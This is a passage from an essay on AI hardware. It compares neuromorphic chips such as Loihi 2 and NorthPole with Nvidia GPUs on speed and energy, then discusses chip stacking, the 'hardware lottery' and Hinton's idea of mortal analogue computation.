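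|---|---:|---:|
| Writing one answer, tokens per second | 41.5 | 13.5 |
| Writing one answer, energy per token | 405 mJ | 9,800 mJ |
| Reading a 16,000-token text, tokens per second | 6,632 | 84,600 |
| Reading a 16,000-token text, energy per token | 3.7 mJ | 0.9 mJ |

Loihi 2 easily outperforms the H100 when the H100 generates a single answer, but it is slower and uses more energy when the H100 can reuse its weights across a long text. A GPU gets the same advantage from serving many users at once. The model was also weak, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for a transformer only about a third larger. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of that difference to training.

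IBM's NorthPole comes closest to competing in a data centre. It runs ordinary neural networks without spikes and stores all the weights on the chip, spread across 256 small cores. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 of these chips running a model with 8 billion weights. Each of 28 simultaneous users received about 360 tokens a second, which is very fast.

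The rack could run three copies of the model, producing about 30,000 tokens a second on 30 kilowatts, or one joule per token. An H100 at 10% of its peak, with its power doubled to cover cooling and other equipment, would use about 0.23 joules per token. So NorthPole's advantage is speed for each user, at least when GPUs are busy. The rack's 288 chips together have less memory than a single H100, and the 120-billion-weight model that OpenAI released openly would fill 440 NorthPole chips. Before using NorthPole, DeBole and colleagues had to fine-tune their model on eight H100s for up to two weeks.

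In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) argues that neuromorphic engineers should stop trying to make arithmetic more energy-efficient. The brain of a person talking at 200 words a minute uses about 6 joules per word, and language models on GPUs that serve many users at once already use less. The brain's remaining advantages are enormous memory, efficiency without thousands of users, and lifelong learning. Those advantages would matter most in a robot or a hearing aid, which serves one user and can't draw kilowatts.

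### Ordinary hardware is borrowing the same ideas

The industry has adopted parts of Mishra's remedy without building a brain-like computer. High-bandwidth memory already stacks 12 or more chips. Manufacturers also bond finished chips directly together, sometimes with their circuit sides facing, so that thousands of tiny copper contacts replace a few long wires. AMD's MI300 AI chips, introduced in 2023, put processors on top of chips that contain cache memory.

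Light is replacing electrical signals over longer distances. Google has connected racks of its AI chips through optical switches for several years, and Nvidia has introduced network switches with optical parts in the same package as the chip. *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (Morgan, 2026) describes a company that wants to connect AI systems with optical switches. These links carry data between chips and racks, whereas Mishra wants light to travel between layers of a single stack, which is much harder.

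Other chips do arithmetic inside the memory. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports that one such chip, from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reconstructed the folds of a brain's surface in less than half a second. That was 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100, but it was one specialised task, and the A100 dates from 2020.

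"2D von Neumann silicon" is therefore a poor description of a modern AI machine. The label also combines two properties, a flat layout and a von Neumann design, that can occur separately. NorthPole is flat but keeps memory and arithmetic together. A GPU with stacked memory is partly three-dimensional but still fetches its weights from outside the processor. Even in SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic machine, each of the 152 main cores is a small von Neumann computer with instructions and data in its own 128-kilobyte memory.

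Mishra's barriers are therefore better understood as inefficiencies that designers can reduce step by step. If future GPUs have more layers, shorter wires and more local memory, they will become more like the proposed machine without anyone having to choose between two kinds of substrate.

### The hardware lottery

GPUs could also have held AI back indirectly. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, a good idea that looked like a bad one for decades because the right chips weren't available. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but deep networks took off only around 2012, when researchers began training them on GPUs, chips designed for video games.

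The same could now be happening to whatever comes after the transformer. Chip designers build circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers because transformers need them, and researchers choose transformers partly because those circuits are fast. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an alternative way of recognising images. Google researchers found them hard to run efficiently because their unusual operations didn't fit standard software and chips.

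The experiment by Abreu and colleagues contains a small example. On an H100, their unusual model ran at roughly half the speed of a similar transformer on a 500-token text but was 40% faster at 16,000 tokens. A researcher who tested only short texts might have dropped it. Scholze and colleagues also point to language models that activate only a few of a million tiny subnetworks for each token, an irregular kind of work that GPUs do badly.

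Hooker's argument is good evidence that the success of transformers doesn't make them the best possible design, but it doesn't show that a better one exists. Neuromorphic researchers have had their own chips since the early 1990s but haven't yet found an algorithm that makes those chips the obvious choice for general AI, though they have had far less money. Researchers can also test an idea that suits GPUs poorly on GPUs at small scale, as Abreu and colleagues did, so the hardware lottery mostly affects ideas that show their value only at large scale.

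If reliance on GPUs has kept researchers from finding a better algorithm, AGI might arrive sooner or run more cheaply on other hardware. That wouldn't mean AGI is impossible on GPUs, since a transformer could still reach it with more computation than the better algorithm needs.

### Mortal computation

Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights give the same results on any working copy of a chip. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a more radical change, giving up this separation to save energy.

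An analogue chip can represent a neuron's activity as a voltage and a connection's weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. The current through the connection is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up:

total current = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

An analogue chip multiplies and adds through the physics of its circuits, without the many transistors that a digital multiplier has to switch. But no two analogue chips are identical, so each has to learn weights that work with its own irregularities, and those weights are of little use on another chip. When the hardware fails, what it has learned is lost, which is why Hinton calls this *mortal computation*.

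An irregular analogue chip also needs a different way of learning. The standard method, *backpropagation*, works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate description of what every part of the network does, which nobody has for such a chip. Hinton's alternative lets each layer adjust itself towards its own goal of being very active for real data and less active for false data. He tested it mainly on small image problems, and it hasn't replaced backpropagation.

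A larger drawback is the loss of exact copying. A single mortal device reading 10,000 tokens a second would need more than four years to read Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. Several devices couldn't share the work as copies of a digital model do, because they couldn't combine their weights. One device would have to teach another, with the student learning to imitate the teacher's answers. People have the same problem. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that human speech carries about 10 bits a second. At that rate, sending the contents of a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 50,000 years, though much of that information would be redundant.

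Hinton later concluded that digital intelligence may be better wherever energy is cheap, because it shares knowledge well. That reverses Mishra's emphasis on saving energy.

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta starts from a similar point but is more pessimistic, concluding that human-like AGI isn't feasible on digital hardware and would probably require something close to living tissue. Using more of a material's properties allows signalling with less energy, but makes the code harder to transfer to a different material. For example, a forearm that signals only "up" or "down" carries one bit, while one that can point in many directions carries much more. Evolution was under pressure to save energy, so it probably used every helpful property of living cells, including their chemistry, whereas neuromorphic chips mostly copy only the electrical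 spikes.

The argument gives good reason to expect that imitating a brain in detail would take a lot of resources. But Chirimuuta's "human-like AGI" includes consciousness and understanding, and is supposed to work by approximating the brain's methods. The paper explicitly allows for digital systems with an alien kind of intelligence, so it offers little evidence against a machine that does people's cognitive work by other methods.

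An emulation on Mishra's machine would be at least partly tied to its particular hardware, because the machine stores connection strengths as analogue quantities. An emulation that worked on one stack might behave differently on another, and the machine's owners would have to measure and correct the differences across 10 trillion connections. A GPU cluster would use far more electricity to run the same emulation, but anyone with a second cluster could copy the emulation exactly.
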